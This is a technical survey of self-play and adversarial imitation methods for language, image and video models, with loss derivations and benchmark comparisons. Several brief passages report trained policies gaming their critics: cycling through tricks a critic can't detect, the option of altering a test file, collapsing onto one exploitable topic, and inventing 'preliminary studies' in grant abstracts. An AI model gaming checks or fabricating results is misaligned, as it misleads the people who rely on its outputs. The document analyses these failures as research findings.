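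$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\Big[\big(\beta\,\Delta_t(y)-\tfrac1c\big)^2\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\Big[\big(\beta\,\Delta_t(y')+\tfrac1c\big)^2\Big]$$

This pushes the reward of demonstrations towards $1/c$ and that of the policy's samples towards $-1/c$. Responses that both sources give end up in between, and the ideal reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac1c\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)-\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)+\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

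At the paper's setting of $c=2$, every response's reward lies between −0.5 and 0.5. In the 80/20 example, the reward is 0.12 for A and −0.21 for B. A further term penalizes large changes in log-probability within a round. Removing it lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 71.9% to 70.1%, and lowered three other scores by less than half a point each.

Li and colleagues also prove that, with a linear loss, the average of the policies from $K$ rounds comes within a distance proportional to $R^2/\sqrt{K}$ of equilibrium, where $R$ is the largest reward allowed. Halving $R$ cuts the number of rounds needed to reach a given distance by a factor of 16, though part of that saving comes from a change of units, because the distance is measured in reward. The theorem assumes that the model can reproduce the expert exactly, and it applies to the average policy, whereas developers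 use the last one.

Gradient measurements give more direct evidence of instability. Under SPIN, the gradient's norm (overall size) started near 10⁴ and fell to about 10⁻⁴. Under SPIF, it stayed between about 10 and 100. The difference at the start probably comes from β alone, because when a round begins, both losses have the same gradient apart from a factor of β/2. That factor is 0.05 for SPIN (β = 0.1) and 0.0005 for SPIF (β = 0.001).

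SPIN's collapse reflects the form of its loss. The DPO weight falls towards zero as the log-probability gap between demonstrations and samples widens, and a gap of about 190 would shrink the gradient by a factor of 10⁸. SPIF's weights barely change because its targets are so far away. At β = 0.001, a reward of 0.5 requires the log-probability to rise by 500. In a 256-token response, every token would have to become about seven times as probable, which is impossible for tokens that already have a probability above one seventh. The penalty on large changes may therefore restrain the policy more than the limit on the reward does.

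Li and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations and repeated each run five times. The table gives average scores on four tests of science, general knowledge and common sense, after three rounds of self-play.

| Model | Before training | SFT | SPIN | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 | 66.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 | 65.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.35 | 74.02 |

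SPIN and SFT score within 0.2 points of each other on every model, as we would expect if they share a goal. SPIF beats SFT by 1.8 points on the smallest model but only 0.7 on the largest, and its lead on individual tests ranges from 0.25 to 2.65 points. Its lead is larger in school mathematics, where it scores 88.6% against SFT's 85.7% with Qwen3-4B, and 40.4% against 36.9% with Mistral. In a longer run, SPIF's scores levelled off after the third round.

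### Keeping a signal when the gap closes

A pair whose two responses are identical contributes only a constant to SPIN's loss, because any change in the policy affects both rewards equally. *SPACE* argues that this is why SPIN becomes unstable. As the policy improves, its responses become more like the demonstrations, and in the limit every policy has the same loss.

That limit is more extreme than it sounds, because a policy can match the expert's distribution while the two responses in a pair still usually differ, as long answers nearly always do. In that case, SPIN's loss still has a single minimum, at the current policy, because each response is equally likely to be the positive or the negative. The argument applies best to tasks with short or standard answers.

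SPACE's remedy is to classify each response separately as a demonstration or a sample, using noise-contrastive estimation. With one sample per demonstration, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta_t(y)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\Delta_t(y')\big)\big]$$

If a demonstration and a sample are identical, the two terms pull in opposite directions and balance at $\Delta_t=0$, so the loss keeps the policy where it is. The loss also prevents a problem that SPIN shares with DPO. In the first SPIN round, the implicit reward of the demonstrations fell, and the gap between demonstrations and samples widened only because the samples' reward fell faster. Under SPACE, the demonstrations' reward rose.

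The experiments used the base version of Mistral 7B, 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations and ten tests. SPIN's average score started at 48.4%, peaked at 49.3% in the third round and fell to 48.6% by the fifth. SPACE's average rose every round and reached 52.4%. Gains in mathematics, instruction-following and TruthfulQA made up about three-quarters of that rise. SPACE also outscored SFT on 200,000 demonstrations. Each round took about four hours on eight H100 GPUs.

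SPACE and SPIN differ in β as well as in the form of the loss. SPACE's formula contains no β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. At that setting, the exact minimum of either method's loss is the expert's distribution. At SPIN's usual β of 0.1, the minimum lies far beyond that distribution. Running SPIN at β = 1 would show how much of SPACE's improvement comes from classifying responses separately. On Li and colleagues' four benchmarks, SPACE beat SPIN by only 0.3 to 0.9 points after three rounds. SPIN's average fell in the third round on just one of the three models, by about 0.1 points.

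*Triplets Better Than Pairs* proposes T-SPIN, which keeps the comparison between responses but adds an older one. Let $y_0$ be a response from the initial model. T-SPIN minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+0.1\,\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second comparison ranks the latest policy's samples above the initial model's, much as DITTO's intermodel pairs do. It still provides a signal when the demonstration and the latest sample are indistinguishable.

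T-SPIN also has no reference model. SPIN's loss, like DPO's, measures how much log-probabilities have changed from the reference model rather than the final probabilities. In nearly half of the pairs in SPIN's second round, the demonstration had the higher reward but the lower probability. T-SPIN avoids this mismatch by comparing the probabilities directly.

However, removing the reference model changes where training would end. Suppose again that the expert answers A 80% of the time and the policy 50%. The exact minimum of the first comparison is a policy that gives A 80% of the time. But in the next round, demonstrations and samples have the same distribution, so neither answer wins more often and the minimum returns to 50%. The comparison with the initial model raises it only to 54%. The actual runs improved steadily, so they must have stopped well before reaching these minima.

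T-SPIN raised the average score of a version of Zephyr-7B, a chat model based on Mistral, from 38.6% to 43.5% on ten tests after five rounds. SPIN peaked at 41.1%, and T-SPIN without the comparison to early responses reached 41.8%. SFT scored 42.0% with four times as many demonstrations and 40.7% with the same number. About four-fifths of T-SPIN's final lead over the larger SFT run comes from one test, IFEval. SFT was still better at school mathematics, scoring 42.3% against T-SPIN's 40.7%.

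### RARO: a critic that compares and reasons

These losses all require the probability of the expert's response, which is hard to compute for a model that reasons before it answers. Demonstrations often contain only the final answer, and many different lines of reasoning $z$ could lead to it:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_z\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)$$

Summing over every possible line of reasoning is infeasible. A separate critic avoids this problem because it scores only the answer, and reinforcement learning can then reward whatever reasoning produced it.

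Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, introduce Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO) on this principle. Their derivation starts from the same goal as SFT, making the expert's answers as probable as possible, and arrives at a contest. A single language model plays both roles. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy reasons about a question and writes several answers.
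2. The critic sees each answer next to the expert's, reasons about both, and either picks the one it takes for the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, about 0.55 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO updates the model in both roles.

With these rewards, the critic's best strategy is to declare a tie whenever its confidence is below 55%. In an earlier design, the critic judged one answer at a time, which gave the policy much noisier rewards. As the policy's answers became more like the expert's, the critic could do no better than chance.

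Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their version of Countdown has four numbers and a target of 24, and GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems, for which they kept only the final answers. For poetry, the expert answers were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's collection. GPT-5 wrote the prompts for these poems and compared the model's poems with the originals.

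Iterative DPO runs for three rounds, pairing each demonstration with a new model sample in each round, and the table reports the result from the best round. "Own-probability reward" is reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning when it raises the probability the model assigns to the expert's answer.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poems preferred to the original, 7B |
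|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4% | 33.0% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Own-probability reward | 2.2% | 37.7% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | not applicable |

RARO beat every method that had no answer checker. But SFT and iterative DPO trained on bare answers, so neither encouraged the model to reason at length, and both made the 7-billion-parameter model worse on DeepMath. Some of RARO's lead over them comes simply from training the model to reason. The own-probability reward also trains reasoning, so it is the fairer comparison on DeepMath, where RARO still led it by about 8 points at 7 billion parameters.

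On Countdown, the trained model tried combinations one after another and rejected those that came out too high or too low. Its accuracy rose to 61.3% when it could reason for twice as long as in training, while SFT's accuracy didn't change. Using the critic after training to pick among 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath to 68.4%.

The contest needs several safeguards to stay stable. Without past answers in the critic's training data, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, until the critic defaulted to declaring ties. To prevent this, half of the critic's training pairs come from a replay buffer of answers from earlier in the run. Removing the buffer lowered DeepMath accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT. A critic without reasoning labeled everything a tie,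 and accuracy was 35.9%. In the poetry runs, the rewards oscillated even with all the safeguards in place. Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with an answer checker, and RARO needed more steps.

### RAL: the critic's probability as the reward

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, return to a critic that judges one answer at a time. In their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the critic is a separate language model that estimates the probability that an answer came from the reference set rather than the policy. That probability is the policy's only reward, except that badly formatted responses get zero. The critic doesn't reason or see the policy's reasoning.

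A critic that is too good gives every sample a reward near zero, leaving the policy little to learn from. RAL therefore skips most critic updates while the critic's recent accuracy is above a threshold (75% or 90%, depending on the task). Some earlier adversarial methods for language models needed more supervision than RARO or RAL. TextGAIL trained its generator on the expert's full responses, which for a reasoning model would have to include the reasoning. VARL multiplies the critic's score by an answer checker's verdict.

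Bou and colleagues first chose three tasks with checkable answers and used the checker only for evaluation. The policies were Qwen3 models that multiplied four-digit numbers, solved Countdown puzzles by editing a Python file, or converted SMILES strings, a text notation for molecules, into chemical formulas. The table shows accuracy for every task except Countdown-Code, for which it shows average reward, with 0.2 given for a valid submission that fails.

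| Task and policy size | SFT | RAL, smaller critic | RAL, larger critic | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6B | 0.5% | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) | 93.8% |
| Countdown-Code, 1.7B | 44.9% | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) | 85.8% |
| Molecular formulas, 8B | 94.5% | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) | 67.9% |

With a large critic, RAL did as well as an answer checker on the first two tasks, although it trained for longer, and did better on molecular formulas. A checker gives no signal when all of a policy's attempts at a question are wrong, but the critic can still score some wrong formulas above others. Multiplying the critic's reward by the checker's gave 77.6%, which was also better than the checker alone.

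Training against a critic is worth the extra compute when the answer depends on steps that the demonstrations leave out. In multiplication, for example, imitating the answers taught the model almost nothing. Where a model can learn to produce the answer directly, plain imitation may work better and take less compute. On molecular formulas, SFT beat every reinforcement learning method without any reasoning, and it beat RAL by 13 points.

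### Quality or resemblance

A critic receives reward for distinguishing the expert's demonstrations from the policy's outputs, so it can rely on any consistent difference between them, even a superficial one such as length or formatting. Bou and colleagues argue that this problem corrects itself. Once the policy has copied the superficial features, they no longer distinguish it from the expert, so the critic has to find deeper ones.

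The multiplication results fit this account. The critic gave higher scores to answers closer to the true product, and larger critics tracked the error more closely. But a number leaves little room for style, and the critics' instructions helped them. The multiplication instructions described the reference answers as exact products, and the Countdown-Code instructions spelled out what makes a solution valid. The Countdown-Code critic was also told whether the policy had altered the test file, which no reference solution did. That may be why the policy rarely cheated this way.

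The critic could also have memorized the answers. The multiplication runs went through their 20,000 questions about 19 times, and a critic that remembers each product can check answers against memory. A larger critic would probably memorize faster. RARO's critic has a more direct advantage on DeepMath because it sees the correct final answer next to the policy's and may only need to check whether they match. In both cases the policy still learned to solve new problems, but these possible shortcuts make the results weaker evidence that a critic can work out for itself what makes an answer good.

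In a harder, open-ended writing test, Bou and colleagues asked a Qwen3 policy for a plausible research abstract without naming a field, while all the reference abstracts were biomedical. With a critic that kept learning, nearly all the policy's abstracts became biomedical, and their variety recovered after an initial fall. For comparison, they used a fixed critic, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told the field and shown a real abstract each time. With this critic, the policy's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. Continuing to train the critic thus prevents the policy from exploiting one fixed weakness.

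The last experiment used RAL to train a 32-billion-parameter policy, with a 235-billion-parameter critic, to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant proposals from their titles alone. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract and had to identify the generated one. People with or working towards biomedical doctorates were wrong 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were wrong 44% of the time for the same model before training, and 21% to 37% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A panel of five language models did better than the people. It was wrong 35% of the time for the RAL-trained policy and at most 4% of the time for the others, so detectable differences remained.

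These figures measure how closely the abstracts resemble real ones. Evaluators mistook the untrained Qwen model's abstracts for real ones more often than abstracts from much stronger models, which suggests they weren't choosing the better science. One of RAL's most successful abstracts proposes a drug for kidney injury and reports that "our preliminary studies" in mice showed it working better than the leading candidate. The policy was given only a title, so it made these studies up. Real proposals usually describe preliminary results, and a critic that cannot check the facts rewards a convincing fabrication as much as a true report.

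Methods without a separate critic have the same weakness. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks where to try traditional sweets in Jaipur, and the demonstration recommends a named shop with a 300-year history. Before training, the model recommends a market district. After one round of training, it copies the form of the expert's answer but not the content, naming a "Jaipur Sweet Shop", giving a street corner and saying the shop has been open for over 100 years.

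The poetry results give better evidence of quality, because GPT-5 judged the poems on literary merit and on how well they followed the prompt, and RARO did not use its verdicts in training. However, Cai and colleagues could not extract a stable set of standards from their critic, whose preferences changed considerably during training. For grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues suggest giving the project's real results to both the policy and the critic, so that the critic can penalize claims that contradict them.

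## Image generators: ranking expert images above the model's own

An image generator, like a reasoning model, can reach the same result by many routes, so the result's probability is hard to compute. The main methods for training image generators on expert images instead use the model's error in predicting the noise in an image, which is easier to measure.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

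A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 at $t=0$, where the image is clean, to nearly 0 at the last step $T$, where the image is almost entirely noise. A neural network receives the noisy image, the prompt $c$ and the step number $t$, and predicts the noise. SFT minimizes the squared error of this prediction on the expert's images. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise it predicts, often over 20 to 50 steps.

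Each step assigns probabilities to the slightly cleaner images that could come next, so the probability of one whole sequence is a product, as it is for the tokens of a text. The probability of the finished picture is a sum over every sequence that ends in it:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,dx_{1:T}$$

*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) gives this as the reason DPO's log-probability ratios cannot be computed directly for a diffusion model.

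### Diffusion-DPO and SPIN-Diffusion

Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models in 2023. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, adds noise to an image and measures how much better the trained model predicts that noise than the reference model does:

$$G(x)=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

This denoising gain takes the place of $\Delta(y)$, the change in a response's log-probability. The substitution works because each denoising step follows a normal distribution, whose log-probability is a squared error apart from constants. For a preferred image $x^w$ and a rejected image $x^l$, the loss is

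$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(k\,G(x^w)-k\,G(x^l)\big)\Big]$$

where $k$ combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level.

The exact loss for whole sequences would average the gains over all steps before applying σ. Diffusion-DPO instead picks one random step per update and applies σ there, which takes much less computation. According to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), this gives an upper bound on the exact loss, by Jensen's inequality. For example, if two steps have scaled differences in gain of 2 and −2, the exact loss is 0.693 (the loss at their average, zero), and the upper bound is 1.127 (the average of their two losses). Training lowers the upper bound, which doesn't guarantee that the exact loss falls.

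Diffusion-DPO needs labelled pairs. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed that requirement in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* by applying SPIN to images. In SPIN-Diffusion, each update trains the model to predict noise better on the expert's images and worse on images from the previous round's model. They prove, as was proved for SPIN, that with a suitable β, training stops only where SFT could not improve the model further.

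They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022, on the images that users had preferred in Pick-a-Pic. Several neural networks scored the results:

- PickScore, HPS and ImageReward learned from people's choices between generated images. PickScore's training data came from Pick-a-Pic itself.
- The Aesthetic score estimates visual appeal.

After three rounds, SPIN-Diffusion beat the original model on 91.6% of test prompts by the combined scores, compared with 73.2% for SFT and 84.8% for Diffusion-DPO. SFT stopped improving after about 50,000 examples.

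SPIN-Diffusion had its largest lead over Diffusion-DPO on the Aesthetic score, winning 86.8% of comparisons, versus 62.4% on PickScore. But Yuan and colleagues checked how often each score agreed with the users' own choices in Pick-a-Pic. PickScore agreed on 74% of pairs and the Aesthetic score on only 52%, barely better than guessing, so the 86.8% win rate is weak evidence of what those users would have preferred.

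### A ranking condition without a separate critic

SPIN-Diffusion trains in rounds, and each round adds settings to tune. Wu and colleagues propose a single-stage alternative, Diffusion Denoising Ranking Optimization (Diffusion-DRO). It starts from the condition used in apprenticeship learning, that expert images $\bar x_0$ should have at least as high an average reward as the policy's images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar x_0\sim\mathcal{D}(c)}\big[r(\bar x_0,c)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x_0,c)\big]$$

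To avoid alternating between reward and policy, as apprenticeship learning does, Wu and colleagues define the reward through a second diffusion model, $p_\phi$, and apply it to the whole sequence from noise to picture:

$$R_\phi(x_{0:T},c)=\beta\log\frac{p_\phi(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

This is DPO's reward formula for sequences. As in SPIN, the reward model is then the best policy for its own reward, so no separate policy has to be trained.

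The expert's lead in reward then becomes a difference between two denoising gains:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{margin}=\;&\lVert\bar\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(\bar x_t)\rVert^2-\lVert\bar\epsilon-\epsilon_\phi(\bar x_t)\rVert^2\\&-\Big(\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t)-\epsilon_\phi(x_t)\rVert^2\Big)\end{aligned}$$

The formula uses three copies of the network: the frozen reference model, the model in training ($\phi$) and the sampler ($\theta$), which produces the negatives. The first line is the gain on an expert image with noise $\bar\epsilon$ added. The second line uses an image $x_t$ that the sampler has partly denoised, and treats the sampler's noise prediction as correct.

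Maximizing the margin means minimizing the following, once the terms that don't depend on $\phi$ have dropped out:

$$\lVert\bar\epsilon-\epsilon_\phi(\bar x_t)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t)-\epsilon_\phi(x_t)\rVert^2$$

The first term is exactly the SFT loss on expert images. The second rewards the trained model for differing from the sampler on the sampler's own images. Because the margin isn't inside a σ, averaging over random steps gives the exact value without Jensen's inequality. But the second term has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing the loss by increasing this difference indefinitely.

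### The threshold and the copied sampler

To prevent this, Wu and colleagues use a thresholded ranking loss, $\max(m,\,-\text{margin})$, with $m=-0.001$. Once the margin for a pair exceeds 0.001, the loss is flat and the pair no longer affects the model. The program applies the threshold at one random step at a time, so its loss is again an upper bound on a loss with the threshold applied to the whole sequence.

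One training step works as follows:

1. Pick a prompt with an expert image, and a random noise level.
2. Add that much noise to the expert image.
3. Run the sampler on the same prompt, from pure noise down to the same level.
4. Compute the margin, and update the trained model if the margin is below the threshold.
5. Every $M$ steps, copy the trained model's weights into the sampler.

Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing $M$. If the program copies the weights too often, the trained model has little chance to learn the difference between the expert and the sampler. If it copies them too rarely, the model overfits to an outdated sampler. They set $M$ to 1 in all their experiments.

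At that setting, the sampler and the trained model are identical whenever the program computes an update. The disagreement between them is zero, and so is its gradient, because a square is flat at its minimum. The negatives therefore don't push the model away from anything. Every pair contributes either an ordinary SFT update on the expert image or nothing, and the negative's only role is to help decide which. This resembles the result of Pan and colleagues that fresh negatives cancel out on average, except that here the cancellation is exact for every pair. (The program also keeps a running average of the weights. Sampling from that average would leave a small push, but the published algorithm copies the current weights.)

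With identical copies, the margin is the gain on the expert image minus the squared distance between the trained model's and the reference model's predictions on the policy's image. Suppose the reference model's error on an expert image is 0.120 and the trained model's is 0.115, a gain of 0.005. If the squared distance is 0.003, the margin is 0.002 and training skips the pair. If it is 0.006, the margin is −0.001 and training continues. The threshold works as a stopping rule for each expert image. More drift makes training continue for longer, so the threshold doesn't restrain drift as a KL penalty would.

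With a larger $M$, the second term would have a real effect, pushing the trained model further in whatever direction it had moved since the last copy, much as stale negatives do in SPIN.

The paper's abstract says the method combines expert demonstrations with negatives generated by the policy, while its method section says the approach eliminates the reliance on negative samples. The two statements are consistent if the second refers to collected data. Nobody has to supply or label rejected images, because the model generates the negatives as it trains.

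### The experiment with 500 images

Wu and colleagues scored the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 with HPSv2, a version of HPS, and used the 500 highest-scoring images as demonstrations instead of recruiting experts. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 1,600 steps of 256 images each, so every expert image appeared about 800 times. Training took 20 to 25 hours on four RTX 3090 graphics cards.

Each model generated five images for each of 500 test prompts, and the comparison uses the one with the median PickScore. The table gives the share of prompts on which Diffusion-DRO's image scored higher. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. "Diffusion-DPO after SFT" was trained first on the same 500 images as Diffusion-DRO and then on labelled pairs.

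| Diffusion-DRO against | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87.8% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 48.4% |
| SFT on the 500 images | 71.2% | 58.0% | 57.8% | 66.4% |
| SPIN-Diffusion | 56.2% | 64.8% | 70.6% | 58.2% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 78.4% | 83.2% | 84.2% | 41.4% |
| Diffusion-DPO after SFT | 64.0% | 55.0% | 56.2% | 59.0% |

Much of the improvement comes from the 500 images themselves. SFT on them achieved two-thirds of Diffusion-DRO's average gain in PickScore and 87% of its gains in the Aesthetic score and ImageReward. The comparison favored SFT, since Wu and colleagues picked its best checkpoint by PickScore on the test prompts. Diffusion-DRO also outperformed SFT when they varied the number of expert images.

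If the updates are SFT updates with some pairs skipped, the remaining lead must come from the skipping or from other differences in training. Skipping could plausibly help when a model sees each image 800 times, because it stops training on images the model has already learned. The experiments don't vary the threshold or the copying interval, so they don't test this. Running SFT with the same stopping rule but no generated negatives would help show whether the negatives are needed.

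The comparison with SPIN-Diffusion is less controlled. Wu and colleagues used its published weights, which were trained on a different selection of images, so the 56.2% reflects the choice of data as well as the loss.

In the user study, 35 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared images for each of 60 prompts, and the majority decided the winner. Diffusion-DRO won 75% of prompts against the original model, 66.67% against Diffusion-KTO (which learns from images labelled individually as good or bad) after SFT, and 56.67% against Diffusion-DPO after SFT. The last figure is 34 of 60 prompts, about one standard error above an even split. The study didn't compare Diffusion-DRO with SFT or SPIN-Diffusion, so the evidence that it beats them comes entirely from automatic scores.

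Wu and colleagues left HPSv2 out of the table because they had used it to select the expert images, but PickScore and ImageReward were also trained on people's choices between generated images and may reward the same colours or styles. When the researchers selected the expert images with PickScore instead, Diffusion-DRO scored higher than SFT on HPSv2 for 71.4% of prompts. The lead therefore doesn't depend on one particular score, but this doesn't show that people would notice it.

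The training did little to improve how well images matched their prompts. By CLIP score, Diffusion-DRO beat the original model on 48.4% of the Pick-a-Pic prompts, which is too close to half to indicate a difference, and on 46.6% of 3,200 prompts from another benchmark, HPDv2. Its average score rose slightly on Pick-a-Pic and fell slightly on HPDv2. SFT lowered the average on both, and by more than Diffusion-DRO did on HPDv2.

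Wu and colleagues acknowledge another bias in simulated experts. Simple prompts tend to produce better images, so selecting images by score favors simple prompts, and the model may improve only on those.

### Newer image models

Wu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was already an old model. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) applied the Diffusion-DRO loss to both that model and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which dates from 2024, using 512 professional photographs as the expert images. They then added a second stage of training with Diffusion-DPO, in which each photograph's negative was a damaged copy. To make the copy, one program found the most prominent part of the photograph and an image generator redrew it, usually badly.

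The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. HPSv3 is a newer preference score, and DeQA measures technical image quality.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Diffusion-DRO loss only | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| Damaged copies only | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 |
| Both stages | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Diffusion-DPO on 851,000 labelled pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |

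The Diffusion-DRO loss produced most of the gain in preference scores, and the damaged copies most of the gain in technical quality. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the two stages raised DeQA from 4.09 to 4.26, while Diffusion-DPO lowered it to 3.96. The tables don't show whether the ranking loss improves on plain imitation, because they include no model trained with SFT on the photographs. The PickScore and HPSv3 results are also biased towards the method, because PickScore was used to select the photographs and HPSv3 was trained on the collection they came from.

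In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, popular AI-generated images from the website Civitai gave better results as demonstrations than real photographs on all six scores, including a PickScore of 21.57. The Civitai images may be better examples for this model, or the scores may favour the look of generated images.

*FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with SFT on a much stronger model, FLUX.1-dev. FLUX.1-dev is a flow-matching model, which is closely related to a diffusion model and learns the direction from noise to image. The demonstrations were 13,000 images from Google's Nano Banana Pro, one per prompt. The online DPO run paired each demonstration with fresh samples from the policy. The paper's own method trains a critic alongside the policy, as in adversarial imitation learning. UniGenBench and DPG-Bench test how well images follow their prompts.

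| Method | UniGenBench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 51.84 | 76.74 | 8.71 |
| SFT | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 |
| Online DPO, 400 steps | 62.83 | 84.25 | 10.73 |
| FAIL with policy gradients, 400 steps | 64.75 | 84.59 | 11.41 |

SFT achieved 58% of online DPO's gain on UniGenBench, 48% on DPG-Bench and 28% on HPSv3. In Pan and colleagues' language-model test, it achieved nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval. Different training settings could explain part of this contrast, but another possible reason is specific to image generators. An ideal diffusion model already predicts the noise added to its own images as well as possible, so the effects of fresh negatives would cancel out on average. Real samplers take a limited number of steps, and their images contain flaws that an ideal model's wouldn't. Fresh negatives could teach the model to avoid those flaws. Diffusion-DRO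 would miss this benefit because it measures the trained model against the sampler's own predictions rather than the noise added to finished images.

Ma and colleagues attribute FAIL's lead over online DPO partly to "false negatives", which are good images that online DPO penalizes because the policy generated them. FAIL's critic can instead give such images a high score. However, this version of FAIL collapsed after about 450 steps. A second version, which passes the critic's gradient directly to the image generator, learned more slowly but kept improving for 2,000 steps.

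After training on the demonstrations, FLUX was still worse than Qwen-Image at writing legible text in images. In a separate test with guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence, the stable version of FAIL raised FLUX's score from 32 to 53, while Qwen-Image scored 76. Ma and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can refine abilities from pretraining but can't create new ones.

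### Real videos as demonstrations

Filmed footage can serve as expert demonstrations for video generators. *RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used clips of everyday human actions as positives for CogVideoX-5B, an open video generator. Before training, the model generated three videos from each clip's caption to serve as negatives. These negatives became less representative of the policy's output as the policy changed, although the reference model was slowly updated to follow the policy.

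People ranked videos from five models, and Cheng and colleagues converted the rankings into scores. For overall quality, RealDPO scored 73.3, the original model 65.6 and SFT 58.2, so imitation alone made the videos worse. Scores from an automatic judge, Qwen2-VL, differed much less. On the paper's own test prompts, RealDPO scored 91.7% for motion quality, SFT 90.8% and the original model 90.2%. Cheng and colleagues argue that automatic judges are poor at assessing human movement, which is also why they didn't train against one.

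Later work uses the same pairing. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the LingBot-Video paper, pairs real clips with the model's own videos for the same prompts, to avoid training against a reward model whose weaknesses the generator could exploit. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a variant, DF-DPO, whose negatives are real videos with deliberately added faults. These negatives isolate particular errors but include only the faults someone thought to add, whereas the model's own videos show the mistakes it makes.

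## Choosing between expert and self-generated responses

A preference pair can use an expert's response as the positive and the model's own response as the negative. Developers can also take positives from the model itself or from a weaker model, and negatives from the expert. Several experiments on language models change only one side of the pair at a time, which helps to show what makes a good positive and a good negative.

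### How good the positives need to be

Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and ranked them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 with DPO on different combinations of these responses. The table gives their UltraFeedback results.

| Positive | Negative | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
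| No training | No training | 12.7 | 62.1 | 46.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 61.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 58.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 56.1 |

Replacing the best positives with low-ranked ones lowered the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst negatives with high-ranked ones lowered it by 2.9. However, a better positive also widens the gap between the two responses, so these results don't separate the effect of the positive's quality from the effect of the gap.

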